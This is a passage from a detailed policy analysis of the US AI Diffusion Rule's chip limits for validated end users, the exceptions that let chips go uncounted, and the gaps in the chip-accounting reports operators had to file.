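BIS applied the limit to each company in each country, separately from the country allocation. It set no maximum number of national VEUs in a country, so the effective ceiling on a country's total depended on how many companies BIS was willing to approve. In 2027, three national VEUs in one country could have had 15.2 billion TPP, or about 960,000 H100 equivalents. With the ordinary allocation of 50,000, the country's total would have passed 1 million, about 20 times the allocation alone, before counting small orders or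 the chips of universal VEUs. These figures would have been the same for Iceland and India.

A single company could also have raised its total by getting approved in several countries, because no limit applied to a national VEU's worldwide total. With approval in ten countries, it could have had 3.2 million H100 equivalents in 2027. A company might also have tried to exceed the limit within one country through its affiliates. The regulation counts the chips of parents and subsidiaries together for universal VEUs, but the limits for national VEUs have no such wording. Two sister companies could each have claimed the full amount, though BIS could have refused to approve the second.

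National VEU status was not always an advantage. An Indian company building data centers in France, for example, probably faced no numerical limit under ordinary licenses but would have had one as a national VEU.

### Whether governments had to agree first

The rule is unclear about whether a national VEU needed an agreement between governments. BIS wrote in the section on applications that, before it approved a company, assurances between the United States and the host government "may be sought." But that section also requires applicants to follow guidelines under which a tier-two company is eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the United States.

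The two passages also refer to different governments. If an Indian company wanted to build in Brazil, officials might have asked Brazil for assurances under the section on applications, while the guidelines would have required an arrangement with India. The regulation prevails over the preamble, but both passages are in the regulation, so neither automatically prevails over the other. A cautious applicant would have assumed that it needed the arrangement, since BIS could withdraw a national VEU's status if either government ended the arrangement.

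A well-run operator could have qualified on its own record if the arrangement was optional. If it was mandatory, no tier-two company could have become a national VEU until its government finished negotiating with the United States, and companies had little control over how long that took.

### Twelve months behind the frontier

BIS did not publish the analysis behind its claim that the quarterly limits would stay about 12 months behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models.

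Later estimates from Epoch AI make it possible to check this. Epoch estimates the computing power of large data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The next table shows when the world's largest site reached each limit, and how large the largest site was when that limit was due to take effect. It omits the limits for the first two quarters of 2025 because the largest site already exceeded them when Epoch's series began in August 2024.

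| Limit due to start | Limit (H100 equivalents) | Largest site reached that size | Lag | Largest site when the limit was due to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 80,000 | By August 2024 | At least 11 months | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | September 2024 | 13 months | 300,000 |
| January 2026 | 120,000 | February 2025 | 10 months | 470,000 |
| April 2026 | 170,000 | February 2025 | 13 months | 690,000 |
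| July 2026 | 220,000 | June 2025 | 12 months | 1.1 million (projected) |
| October 2026 | 270,000 | June 2025 | 15 months | 1.1 million (projected) |
| January 2027 | 320,000 | October 2025 | 15 months | 1.1 million (projected) |

The 1.1 million figure is Epoch's projection for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) still ranked it as the world's largest by computing capacity in November.

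This is a good result for a forecast made in January 2025. The lag stays between 10 and 15 months through the start of 2027. But a year's delay was a large handicap in a field growing this fast, and the largest site was three to five times the limit on each of these dates.

The lag grew because BIS underestimated how fast the largest sites would grow. Taken literally, its limits for early 2026 and early 2027 imply a frontier of 120,000 H100 equivalents in January 2025 and 320,000 in January 2026, a 2.7-fold increase. This was close to the historical rate reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold per year between 2019 and 2025. But in Epoch's data, record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold per year. The largest site had 470,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, almost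 50% more than the schedule implied.

A second estimate supports the early part of the comparison. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts Colossus 1, the leading system in March 2025, at 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. That converts to 3.2 billion TPP, or about 200,000 H100 equivalents, the same as Epoch's figure. A national VEU could have had a fifth as much computing power at the time and could not have matched Colossus 1 until July 2026, 16 months later.

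Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that developers do not necessarily devote a whole site to one training run. BIS was concerned with training clusters, and if these were smaller than the sites that housed them, the limits were closer to the frontier than the table suggests. The estimates are also rough. Epoch expects its figures for a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. At the recent rate of growth, an error of that size in computing power would shift the lag by about three and a half months, which is more than the difference between a 12-month lag and a 15-month one.

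The schedule fits the claim much less well in 2027, because the limit does not rise after January. By the end of that year, the lag would have been more than two years. Epoch projects that a site in Iowa will have 3.5 million H100 equivalents by November 2027, and the limit of 320,000 would be 9 percent of that.

### How actual sites compare with the limits

Epoch's list includes several data centers in tier-two countries. Comparing them with the limits gives an idea of whom the limits would have restricted.

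Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, reached 84,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026. As a universal VEU, Oracle would have needed 1.2 million worldwide to stay within the limit of 7 percent in any one country. The large Oracle-owned sites that Epoch tracks had about 600,000 in late May, though the list is incomplete and Oracle surely owned more. As a national VEU in Indonesia, Oracle could have had 170,000 there, regardless of how many it owned elsewhere.

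The British cloud company Nscale had 32,000 H100 equivalents in Sines, Portugal, in April 2026, and Microsoft used them. To own them as a universal VEU, Nscale would have needed a fleet of about 457,000. If Microsoft had owned the same chips in the same building, they would have been within the limit, because the Microsoft-owned sites on Epoch's list totaled about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, enough to allow 90,000 in Portugal.

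The United Arab Emirates has the site closest to a national VEU's limit. Epoch projected that the Emirati company G42 would have 250,000 H100 equivalents at the site in December 2026 for OpenAI to use. The limit for that quarter was 270,000, so the project would have fit if G42 had few other advanced chips in the country. The 2 million H100 equivalents planned for January 2028 would have been more than six times the last limit on the schedule.

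A site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had 280,000 in January 2026, and Epoch does not name the owner of the chips. A single national VEU could not have owned them all, because its limit was 120,000, but three could have owned about 93,000 each. Whether the limits allowed the site would therefore have depended on who owned the chips.

### Shares and fixed quotas

The share limits suited companies with many chips in tier one, where BIS wanted most computing power to stay. They would have made no sense for a tier-two company. An Emirati company with all its chips at home, for example, would have had 100 percent of them in one tier-two country, where the limit was 7 percent.

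To apply a fixed quota, BIS would have needed to know the current quarter and how many chips a company had in one country. To apply a cap based on share, it would also have needed the company's worldwide total, including chips in the United States, where no export license creates a record. An error in the US count would have mattered much less than an equal error in the count for a tier-two country. A company that overstated its US count by 100,000 H100 equivalents would have gained room for only 7,000 more in a tier-two country, the same advantage it could have gained by leaving 7,000 out of its count there.

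A quota requires a forecast, whereas a share adjusts automatically. BIS had to predict the size of training clusters three years ahead, and its error grew with time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the chips delivered worldwide at roughly 15 million H100 equivalents in late 2025. In July 2026, the sites Epoch tracked had about 12 million, or 27 percent of the world's deployed computing power, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in global top 60*. This implies a world total of about 44 million, although the count may include some capacity still under construction.

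For a company that owned a tenth of the world's chips on both dates, the 7 percent limit would have risen from 105,000 to 308,000 H100 equivalents, while the limit for a national VEU rose from 100,000 to 220,000. The country allocation did not rise, so it would have fallen from about 1 in 300 of the world's chips to 1 in 900.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a percentage limit does not cap absolute size. BIS had chosen the quotas to keep national VEUs a year behind the frontier, but the 7 percent limit did not keep universal VEUs any set distance behind it. A company with 16 million H100 equivalents could have built a cluster of 1.1 million H100 equivalents, as large as Colossus 2, in a single tier-two country. BIS relied on other conditions to guard against misuse of such a site, including a ban on training the most advanced closed models outside tier one without its permission.

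Percentage limits also favored the largest companies. In 2027, a universal VEU would have needed about 4.6 million H100 equivalents worldwide before 7 percent of that total exceeded the 320,000 open to a national VEU. Smaller American companies therefore had a reason to seek national status, although they would have had to apply separately for each country. With that status, they would also have been exempt from the 25 and 50 percent limits, which BIS imposed only on companies with universal status.

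Universal status benefited the smallest operators very little. A start-up with 20,000 H100s could have put 1,400 of them in Brazil, fewer than the 1,700 that any eligible buyer could import each year under the exception for small orders.

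## Chips and computing that the limits did not count

A buyer could import advanced chips in several ways without using any of its country's allocation, and the simplest was the exception for small orders. The limits also counted a chip the same whether it was used to train a new model, used to answer customers' questions, or not used at all.

### Small orders

License Exception Low Processing Performance let a buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, confirms that these chips did not count toward the country allocation. BIS calculated use of the allocation by adding up licenses, so it did not include orders small enough to need no license. BIS considered the quantity well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

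The supplier first had to get a signed certificate in which the buyer stated that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year and promised not to pass the chips to prohibited users. The supplier had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. If a shipment came to 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the supplier also had to notify BIS beforehand. The buyer had to notify BIS when it reached its annual limit.

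This paperwork would have given BIS an incomplete record. The certificate describes the type of product but has no space for the quantity. A buyer could have received 1,600 H100s in eight shipments of 200, each just under the level for advance notice, and BIS would have had eight certificates that didn't state how many chips were shipped. The certificate also covers only past deliveries. A buyer that had already received 26 million TPP could have truthfully signed it for an order of another 10 million, and the form would not have shown that the order would break the annual limit.

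Because the limit restarted each January, a buyer could have imported 1,700 H100s in December and 1,700 more a few weeks later.

Companies with a parent in tier three could not use the exception. BIS still requires a license to send these companies advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, because that requirement predates the Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

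The small-order exception may not have applied everywhere in tier two. Another section of the regulations lists the only exceptions suppliers may use to send advanced chips to an older group of controlled countries, which includes much of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS added the new manufacturing exception to that list but not the small-order one. This was probably an oversight, since the small-order exception's text excludes only tier three and Covington treats it as available throughout tier two. A cautious supplier might still have applied for a license, and the chips would then have counted toward the country allocation.

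### Who counted as one buyer

The limit applied to each "ultimate consignee," which the rule's preamble defines as the entity that owns the chips and the regulation defines as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" of them.

The country allocation is about 29.4 times the annual limit for small orders. Thirty buyers that each imported the maximum could therefore have brought in more computing power in one year than the allocation allowed in three, and ten buyers could have done so over the full three years. The table shows, in millions of TPP, how the definition changes the result.

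| Buyers | Maximum if each owner has a limit | Maximum if each ultimate parent has a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 subsidiaries of one company, in one year | 807 | 26.9 |
| 10 subsidiaries of one company, in three years | 807 | 80.7 |
| 30 unrelated companies, in one year | 807 | 807 |

The regulation prevails over the preamble, and Covington also reads the limit as applying to the ultimate parent. On that reading, a company could not have multiplied its allowance by creating subsidiaries, but a multinational with offices in 20 countries would have had to share a worldwide allowance of 1,700 H100s among them.

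BIS did not explain how to apply the parent test to public bodies. If the state counted as the ultimate parent of its ministries and public universities, they would all have shared one allowance. If each body counted as its own parent, a government could have imported the equivalent of the country allocation in a year through 30 of them.

Neither definition would have restricted a group of unrelated companies. Thirty of them could have put their chips in the same building and hired one operator to run them as a cluster of about 51,000 H100s. The exception had no limit per building, and its certificate did not restrict what the buyer trained. This would have been awkward to organize, and a sudden run of large orders might have caught BIS's attention. But it could have produced, without a license, the kind of cluster that BIS wanted to keep out of tier two.

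A company from tier one could have done something similar alone, because the exception let it count chips it owned against the limit of another company that would operate them. An American leasing company could have bought 1,700 H100s for each of 30 Brazilian operators, using their allowances instead of its own, and would then have owned about 51,000 H100s in Brazil. The certificate required the owner's name but not the operator's, so BIS could not have told from it whose allowance a shipment had used.

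### Factories and warehouses

Many AI servers pass through a factory in one country on their way to a customer in another. If BIS had counted every chip that entered a factory, a country with a large electronics industry could have used up its allocation on hardware it was about to export.

License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing covered chips that a private company was developing, producing or storing for later shipment to customers outside tier three. The exception had no limit on total processing performance (TPP), and the chips did not count toward the country allocation. Companies controlled by a non-US government could not use the exception, and no one could use the chips to train AI models.

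In return, the companies sending or transferring the chips had to record how many entered and left each facility, and update those records at least every six months. Suppose a server factory in Malaysia receives 40,000 H100s in half a year, ships 36,000 of them in servers, and scraps 300 that fail testing. It should have 3,700 left. The rule did not mention scrap, so a record with only the required figures would show 4,000.

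At that pace, 80,000 H100s would pass through the factory in a year, well above Malaysia's allocation of 50,000, and none would count against it. The companies kept the factory counts themselves and did not have to send them to BIS. The exception also set no limit on how long chips could stay in a warehouse.

A sale to a local customer ended this treatment. If a Malaysian university had bought 100 of the factory's chips, the seller would have needed a license, because the small-order exception did not cover transfers within a country, and the chips would have counted toward Malaysia's allocation. The university could have imported the same 100 chips directly from Taiwan without a license and without using any of the allocation.

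### Buyers from tier one

Tier-one countries had no allocations, so BIS needed less information about purchases there. Perkins Coie notes that License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization allowed unlimited shipments to companies in tier one if they and their ultimate parents were headquartered there. The buyer signed one certificate, which covered all later shipments. The supplier had to send it to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. A French company with 15,000 H100s might have had no certificate on file with BIS.

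Covington's summary of the licensing policy shows no cap on ordinary licenses for tier-one companies building in tier two. On this reading, an American company without VEU status could have sought a license for 100,000 H100s in Brazil, twice the country's allocation.

Such a company would also have escaped the percentage limits on universal VEUs, but licensing would have been slower and less certain. Each license needed a purchase order and a government review, and BIS could refuse it. An operator that added chips every month had good reason to prefer VEU status, but one planning a single very large site might have done better with a license.

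### Installed computing and used computing

All these exceptions concern chips that the allocations left out. The allocations also gave little information about the work done by the chips they included. That work is

**operations performed = number of chips × peak rate × share of peak achieved × running time**

An allocation restricts only the number of chips and their peak rate. Two companies with 10,000 H100s each would each use 158 million TPP of the country allocation, even if one ran its chips all year at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, performing about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the other never installed its chips.

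The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately regulated the location of chips and model weights rather than access to finished models. A customer's software can send requests to a model on someone else's computers through an application programming interface (API) and get answers without receiving the weights. BIS noted that anyone who has a model's weights can more easily remove the safeguards its developer built in.

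### The few limits on use

The main restriction on use applied to training controlled models, which were closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A VEU needed permission from BIS to do any part of this training outside tier one, or to rent out computing power for it to a company headquartered outside tier one, wherever the chips were. The certificates from buyers under the tier-one exception included a similar restriction on rentals.

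The restrictions therefore depended on how a company had obtained its chips.

| Owner of the chips | Training its own controlled model | Renting chips to a company from outside tier one to train one |
|---|---|---|
| VEU, chips in tier one | Allowed | Needs permission |
| VEU, chips in tier two | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| Buyer under the tier-one exception | Allowed | Needs permission |
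| US company without VEU status, chips in the United States | Allowed | No ban, but BIS advised it to ask whether the customer would export the weights |
| Buyer in tier two with an ordinary license or a small order | No general ban | No general ban |

The last row is surprising because it covers the companies that BIS had examined least. BIS could have added a ban to individual licenses, but small orders had no license to attach it to. BIS probably relied on the quantity limit to prevent large training runs. It also controlled the finished weights, so a company would have needed authorization to send them abroad or transfer them to another company.

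VEUs could fine-tune a controlled model (train it further for a particular purpose) in tier two if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 10^26, which was also the threshold for a controlled model. BIS did not say whether a company could fine-tune the same model several times and use up to 25 percent each time.

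Few tier-two companies could have used this allowance. A VEU could keep controlled weights in a tier-two country only at a secure site that a tier-one company owned or operated. An Emirati VEU running its own data center in Abu Dhabi therefore could not have stored the weights there to fine-tune them.

The definition of a controlled model excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model (one whose weights are public). If open-weight models had improved enough, the threshold would have risen above 10^26 operations, and the ban on training in tier two would have covered fewer models. Companies could also train an open-weight model further without making it a controlled model, and the limit on this extra training was at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

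The rule did not limit the amount of inference, which is the use of a trained model to produce answers. VEUs could sell API access to models or rent out chips for inference, and BIS said it would restrict this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. VEUs still had to keep their chips, including those used for inference, from supporting tier-three militaries and intelligence services, weapons programs, and human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance.

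### A tier-two company that rents chips in tier one

If an Indian company rents 60,000 H100s in France from a French cloud provider, the chips do not count against India's allocation. Buying them for use in India would take 948 million TPP, more than the country's whole allocation.

If the provider bought the chips under the tier-one exception, BIS would have its certificate, because the purchase was well above 253 million TPP, but the certificate names only the provider, not its customers. If the provider was a universal VEU, its chip accounts would show 60,000 H100s in France but would not have to mention the Indian company, since BIS required customer lists only from national VEUs.

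The rental would be legal as long as the Indian company did not train a controlled model. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, the chips would take about 49 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the company could train one model for 30 days without permission, but not for 60. The provider would know how many chips it had rented out and for how long, but it might not know how many operations the chips had performed or whether all of those operations had gone into one model. The company could also split the run between two providers, neither of which would see the total.

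The preamble and the regulation also differ on rentals. The preamble bars rentals "sufficient to train" a controlled model, which a provider could judge from the size of the contract. The certificate in the regulation bars rentals for training a controlled model, so the provider would have to know the customer's purpose.

The rule would not have banned the rental if the chips were in the United States and the provider was not a VEU. BIS instead added a "red flag" to its compliance guidance. A provider helping to train a controlled model for a company from outside tier one should ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to do so. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) warned that a provider could be liable for giving the model's weights to a foreign company's American subsidiary,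 even if the weights never left the country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* said the guidance could greatly expand export controls, depending on how the next administration applied it.

The Indian company could have avoided exporting the weights by leaving them in the United States and serving its customers in India through an API. It would still have needed a license to give its foreign employees access to the weights, because US export law can treat that access as an export even within the United States. But neither the training nor the service would have counted toward India's total.

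### A data center that switches from customers to research

Suppose an American universal VEU has 60,000 H100s in Brazil, all serving customers. On March 1, it moves 40,000 of them to research and trains ten separate models from scratch, using 2 × 10^25 operations for each. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the training takes 146 days and ends in late July.

The company's chip accounts would show 60,000 H100s in Brazil on both February 1 and August 1. No chips crossed a border, so there would be no export to record either.

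The research would also comply with the training ban. It uses 2 × 10^26 operations in total, twice the threshold, but the threshold applies to each model separately, and all ten models fall well below it. A company could therefore have run a large research program in tier two as a series of medium-sized experiments.

If the company had instead put 10^26 operations into one closed model, it would have needed permission. The chip accounts would have looked the same. The evidence would have been in the company's usage logs, which VEUs had to keep from January 2026 and show to BIS on request. BIS required VEUs to log the use of outside APIs and fine-tuning tools in particular, but not to keep a running count of training operations. A company with an ordinary license had no general duty to keep such logs.

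### A large service that never trains a model

In the last case, a Malaysian company obtains licenses for 50,000 H100s and uses them only to run a chatbot. The licenses use up the country's allocation, so other Malaysian companies that need a license face a policy of denial. A training cluster of the same size would have the same effect.

Running at 20 percent of their 16-bit peak, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations a year, three times the threshold for a controlled model. None of these operations would count toward the threshold, because the company is not training a model. BIS would have a record of the 790 million TPP licensed to Malaysia but no measure of how many operations the chips had performed.

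The company could have offered the same chatbot by paying for API access to a model running in Japan. This would have used a similar amount of computing power but none of Malaysia's allocation.

Inference could count toward the threshold if another model was trained on its output. Suppose the company sells its chatbot's unpublished answers to a developer, which uses them for more than 10 percent of a new model's training. The developer would have to add the operations that produced those answers to the new model's total, along with the operations used to train the chatbot if its weights were also unpublished. The added operations could make the new model a controlled one, but Malaysia's total would remain 790 million TPP.

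## The chip accounts that operators had to file

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could track a country's allocation by adding up licenses, but it had no such record for validated end users (VEUs), so it relied on them to report how many chips they had. BIS set out the reporting duties in section 748.15(f) of the regulations and in Supplement No. 10 to part 748, which lists guidelines for data-center VEUs.

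The section 748.15(f) report dates from October 2024. In the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS asked operators to inventory the chips they had received, describe how they were using their computing power, and list their customers and how each one used it. In January 2025 it dropped the questions about use and asked only national VEUs for customer lists. These lists covered "current" customers, so a company that rented chips in February and left in May would not have appeared in the July report.

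Supplement No. 10 asked for much more. Each VEU had to file a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" that also covered its parents and subsidiaries.

| Filing | Who filed | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory report, section 748.15(f) | Every data-center VEU | January 15 and July 15 | Current inventory of chips received; dates of receipt; current customers (national VEUs only) |
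| Chip account, Supplement No. 10 | Every data-center VEU | February 1 and August 1 | Chips bought, approved for export, transferred and installed; total TPP, including chips awaiting installation; attrition |
| Reexport report, section 748.15(f) | Suppliers shipping to a VEU from outside the United States | January 15 and July 15 | The VEU's name and address; destination; quantity, value and export class of the goods |
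| New-site notice | Universal VEUs | 180 days before the first shipment | Address of the site |
| Transfer notice | Universal VEUs | 60 days before moving chips between countries | Not specified |
| Loss report | Every data-center VEU | Within 30 days | Theft, loss or tampering |

In its advance notices, a universal VEU would have had to tell BIS where it planned to build, but not how many chips it planned to install. A company that wanted to open its first Chilean data center on January 1, 2026, using chips it already owned in Brazil, would have had to give BIS the site's address by July 5, 2025. It would also have had to give BIS 60 days' notice before building in a new country.

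Other records stayed with the operator unless BIS asked for them. A VEU had to inspect and count each delivery and keep its records for five years. Its suppliers had to send it written lists of what they shipped, and both sides kept copies. The VEU also needed verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of old chips, so that the chips did not end up in prohibited uses or push anyone over a limit.

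### One operator's half-year

The items in the chip account fit the equation that any warehouse uses for its stock:

**opening stock + receipts − transfers out − attrition = closing stock**

Suppose a national VEU has two data centers in Brazil and owns only H100s. It starts 2026 with 100,000. By the end of June it has received 20,000 more at site A, 2,000 of which are still in crates. It has moved 5,000 from site A to site B, sold 3,000 to a Brazilian bank, and scrapped 920 that failed. Thieves have stolen another 80 from a storeroom. A further 4,000 left Taiwan in late June and have not arrived.

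| Line | Site A | Site B | Total | Record from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, January 1 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | None |
| Receipts | +20,000 | 0 | +20,000 | Supplier's export filing or reexport report |
| Moves between sites | −5,000 | +5,000 | 0 | None |
| Transfers out: sale to the bank | −3,000 | 0 | −3,000 | License for the sale |
| Attrition: failed and scrapped | −620 | −300 | −920 | None |
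| Attrition: stolen | −80 | 0 | −80 | None |
| Closing stock, June 30 | 81,300 | 34,700 | 116,000 | None |

The closing stock is 1.83 billion TPP, well under the 2.69 billion that a national VEU could hold in one country that quarter. The July 15 report would give BIS the closing stock and the dates of the receipts. The August 1 account would add the sale, the moves and the attrition, and BIS could take the opening stock from the previous account.

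Suppliers would also have reported the chips that operators received. Chips shipped straight from Taiwan would have appeared in the supplier's reexport report. Exporters would have declared chips shipped from the United States in the government's electronic export system. A notice to filers, *New BIS License Types*, assigned the code C77 to shipments to national VEUs in that system.

Matching these records to the operator's account would have taken some work. The reexport report gives a quantity of items, and a server with eight H100s can be one item. The supplier in this example might correctly report 3,000 servers for the half-year, while the operator correctly reports 20,000 chips. The servers hold 24,000 chips, but 4,000 were still in transit on June 30.

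BIS would have known about the sale to the bank in advance, because a VEU needed separate authorization to resell chips. But it would have relied on the operator's own count of failed chips. If the company had reported 2,920 failures instead of 920, its reported closing stock would have been 2,000 lower, and BIS could not have found the error by checking other companies' filings. To verify the count, BIS would have had to examine the disposal records or visit the sites.

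The opening stock is also weak evidence. The first account would have been the hardest to confirm because it included chips bought before 2025, often without a license. Any error in it would have carried over into all the later accounts.

Even the theft might have gone unreported for months, because the 30-day deadline appears in a paragraph on shipment security and may not have covered thefts from a storeroom. In that case, BIS might not have learned of a February theft until August, unless the operator treated it as a material change, which VEUs had to report promptly.

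### What counts as stock

The company in the example could defend at least three closing figures: 114,000 chips installed, 116,000 on its premises, or 120,000 if it already owns the ones on their way from Taiwan. The July report covers chips "received," which gives 116,000. The August account includes chips "transferred but not yet installed," which could mean only the 2,000 in crates or also the 4,000 in transit. The limit for national VEUs applies to an "installed base," which suggests 114,000.

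A company close to its limit would have needed to know which chips BIS would count. If BIS had counted only installed chips, the company could have stockpiled others in a warehouse until the next quarterly increase. If BIS had counted every chip the company owned, the company might have exceeded its limit because a shipment arrived early or a building opened late. A workable form would have listed chips in transit, in storage and in use separately, and stated which of these counted toward the limit.

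### Two sets of dates

The reports due on January 15 and July 15 cover the half-year that has just ended. Those deadlines came from the October 2024 rule. BIS edited the paragraph containing them to correct a reporting period that began on June 30 instead of July 1, but did not change the deadlines. Supplement No. 10 sets separate deadlines of February 1 and August 1 for the chip account, which were new in January 2025, but does not specify the period the account covers.

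The regulation is unclear on whether BIS wanted one report or two. A cautious operator would have filed four times a year, mailing the inventory report to a Commerce Department office in Washington and sending the chip account to BIS and "other agencies" that the supplement does not name.

The counting date matters because the limits for national VEUs rose every quarter until 2027. A company with 95,000 H100s in one country in September 2025 would have exceeded the limit of 80,000. By December 31 the limit was 100,000, so a year-end count of the same chips would not have shown a violation. BIS could have found it from the dates of receipt, but only by using them to calculate the September total.

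The February 1 and August 1 dates also applied to the 50 percent limit, which suggests that the chip account was a count on those days. If so, the two reports together would have given BIS a count in every quarter (February 1, June 30, August 1 and December 31), probably by coincidence. A single report every six months could have been more useful if it had listed the date of every movement in or out, because BIS could then have calculated the stock on any day.

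### A misplaced "not"

The most serious drafting problem is in paragraph 10(a) of the supplement, which requires a validated end user (VEU) to report the numbers and types of chips it has bought, transferred and installed. The requirement for installed chips covers all destinations except Macau, the arms-embargoed countries, and "countries not listed" among the tier-one partners. Because that last group includes every tier-two country, the paragraph as printed requires a count of installed chips only in tier one, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was least worried about them. The text on the BIS website has the same wording as the published rule.

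BIS almost certainly did not intend this. Paragraph 12 describes tier two in nearly the same words but without the "not," as destinations other than Macau, the embargoed countries "or those listed" as partners. With the same wording, paragraph 10(a) would have required a detailed list of chips installed in tier two. Paragraph 10(b) would then have supplied the total computing power in tiers one and two together, which BIS needed to calculate the percentage limits.

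Most operators would probably have reported their tier-two chips anyway. Paragraph 10 opens with a request for a complete account, and an Emirati VEU with all its data centers in the UAE would have been unlikely to tell BIS that it had nothing to declare. But BIS would have had a weak case for penalizing a company that followed the text as printed.

Paragraph 10(b) did not fully make up for the error. It requires a "breakdown" of total computing power but does not specify whether by site, country or chip type. A company could have reported 1.83 billion TPP in Brazil, and BIS would not have known whether that meant 116,000 H100s or about 51,000 B200s. BIS would have needed the chip types to compare the account with suppliers' records.

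### Chips that left the account but not the country

BIS counted relocated and resold chips as attrition, even though they still work. The equation subtracts transfers out separately, so an operator that followed BIS's definition of attrition could have subtracted the same chips twice.

In the Brazilian example, the operator might enter the 3,000 chips it sold to the bank as both a transfer and attrition. It might also enter the 5,000 it moved between its own sites as attrition due to relocation. Its closing stock would then be

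**100,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 − (1,000 + 3,000 + 5,000) = 108,000**

The account would be 8,000 chips short, even though all 8,000 would still be in Brazil and the company would still own 5,000 of them. Under a literal reading of the attrition credit, the company could even replace them, so an operator could have made room for 5,000 more chips by moving 5,000 to another site in the same city.

Relocation presumably means a move to another country, and resale means a change of owner. On that reading, each chip that leaves one account should enter another. The chips belong in Brazil's country allocation if the bank is not a VEU, or in the buyer's account if the buyer is another national VEU. The form would have needed to name the buyer and destination for each transfer so that BIS could find the matching entry.

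Universal VEUs also needed to distinguish transfers between countries from attrition, because their limits depended on a worldwide total. If a company with 1 million H100 equivalents moves 10,000 from Brazil to Japan, its Brazilian stock falls but its worldwide total stays the same. If it records the move as attrition in both the Brazilian and worldwide figures, its total falls to 990,000 and its limit in every tier-two country falls by 700.

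The accounts handled replacements better than the country allocation did. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, complained in its comments to BIS that the country caps made no allowance for one-for-one replacement of failed items when a license was necessary. In a VEU's account, the replacement offsets the failed chip, so the total stays the same. The form would still have had to define when a chip counts as failed, since manufacturers repair some chips, which then return to service.

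Upgrades are harder to account for because the new chip is more powerful. Before BIS published the rule, Glueck (2025), an executive vice president at Oracle, asked in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* whether a "technology refresh" would count toward the caps in a draft. Under the published rule, replacing 10,000 H100s with 10,000 B200s would remove 158 million TPP and add 360 million, so a national VEU would use another 202 million of its limit. This assumes the VEU gets rid of the H100s, because the definition of attrition does not clearly cover working chips put into storage.

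### Who reported which chips

Glueck also asked about data centers that a company shares with others or has someone else manage. Because the owner and the operator both had to be VEUs, each had to file an account "for itself." BIS did not specify whether that meant the chips a company owned or the chips it ran. If one VEU owned 30,000 H100s and another operated them, BIS could have counted 60,000 chips if both companies reported them, or none if each left the reporting to the other.

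Corporate groups created the same risk because an account had to include the VEU's parents and subsidiaries. If a parent and its subsidiary were both VEUs, each would have reported the other's chips. The total in a national VEU's account might also have been higher than the amount that counted toward its own limit, and BIS would have had to separate the two.

The supplement requires only the quantities and types of chips. Serial numbers would have let BIS spot a chip that appeared in two accounts. The simplest solution would have been to make the owner responsible for each chip and have the operator confirm the number at its site.

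### The cost of reporting

BIS estimated that the whole rule would add 800 submissions across four existing types of filing, none of them specific to VEU chip accounts. The slowest type, for license exceptions, takes an hour and a half on average. Even if all 800 submissions had taken that long, the total would have been 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks of work for one person. That total looks far too low for a rule under which a single universal VEU might have had to reconcile the inventories of dozens of data centers.

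Early legal guides gave operators little help in estimating how much work the chip accounts would take. Perkins Coie called the rule's controls and exceptions arguably the most complex BIS had ever issued, but mentioned VEU reporting only in a list of requirements. Morrison Foerster and ArentFox Schiff explained the limits for VEUs but didn't describe the chip accounts.

Glueck objected to twice-yearly reporting as one of the terms Washington was imposing on friendly countries. The published rule applied this requirement to VEUs and their foreign suppliers, not to every buyer in a partner country. He also wrote that American cloud providers already monitor their chips closely because the chips earn them money. If so, a large operator would have had most of the numbers on hand, and most of the effort would have gone into fitting them to unclear definitions and collecting them from affiliates.

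The Semiconductor Industry Association similarly complained that the manufacturing exception required "unnecessary internal accounting records" of transfers between companies in the same group. But BIS needed to know where chips were to apply its country limits, and these transfers change the chips' location even though the group still owns the same number.

For some operators, secrecy would have mattered more than time. A count of chips by site reveals how much capacity a company has and how fast it is growing, and a national VEU also had to hand over its customer list. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Fang-Wei Lin, a former lawyer at the chip manufacturer TSMC, and Barath Harithas wrote that national VEU status would come at "a considerable cost." They advised tier-two data centers to consider whether they were willing to disclose trade secrets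 to the US government.

BIS would also have needed people to read the accounts, match them with suppliers' filings and ask about the differences. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that the agency had the resources to carry out the rule, especially while the federal government was cutting staff.

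## Whether the declarations could have been checked

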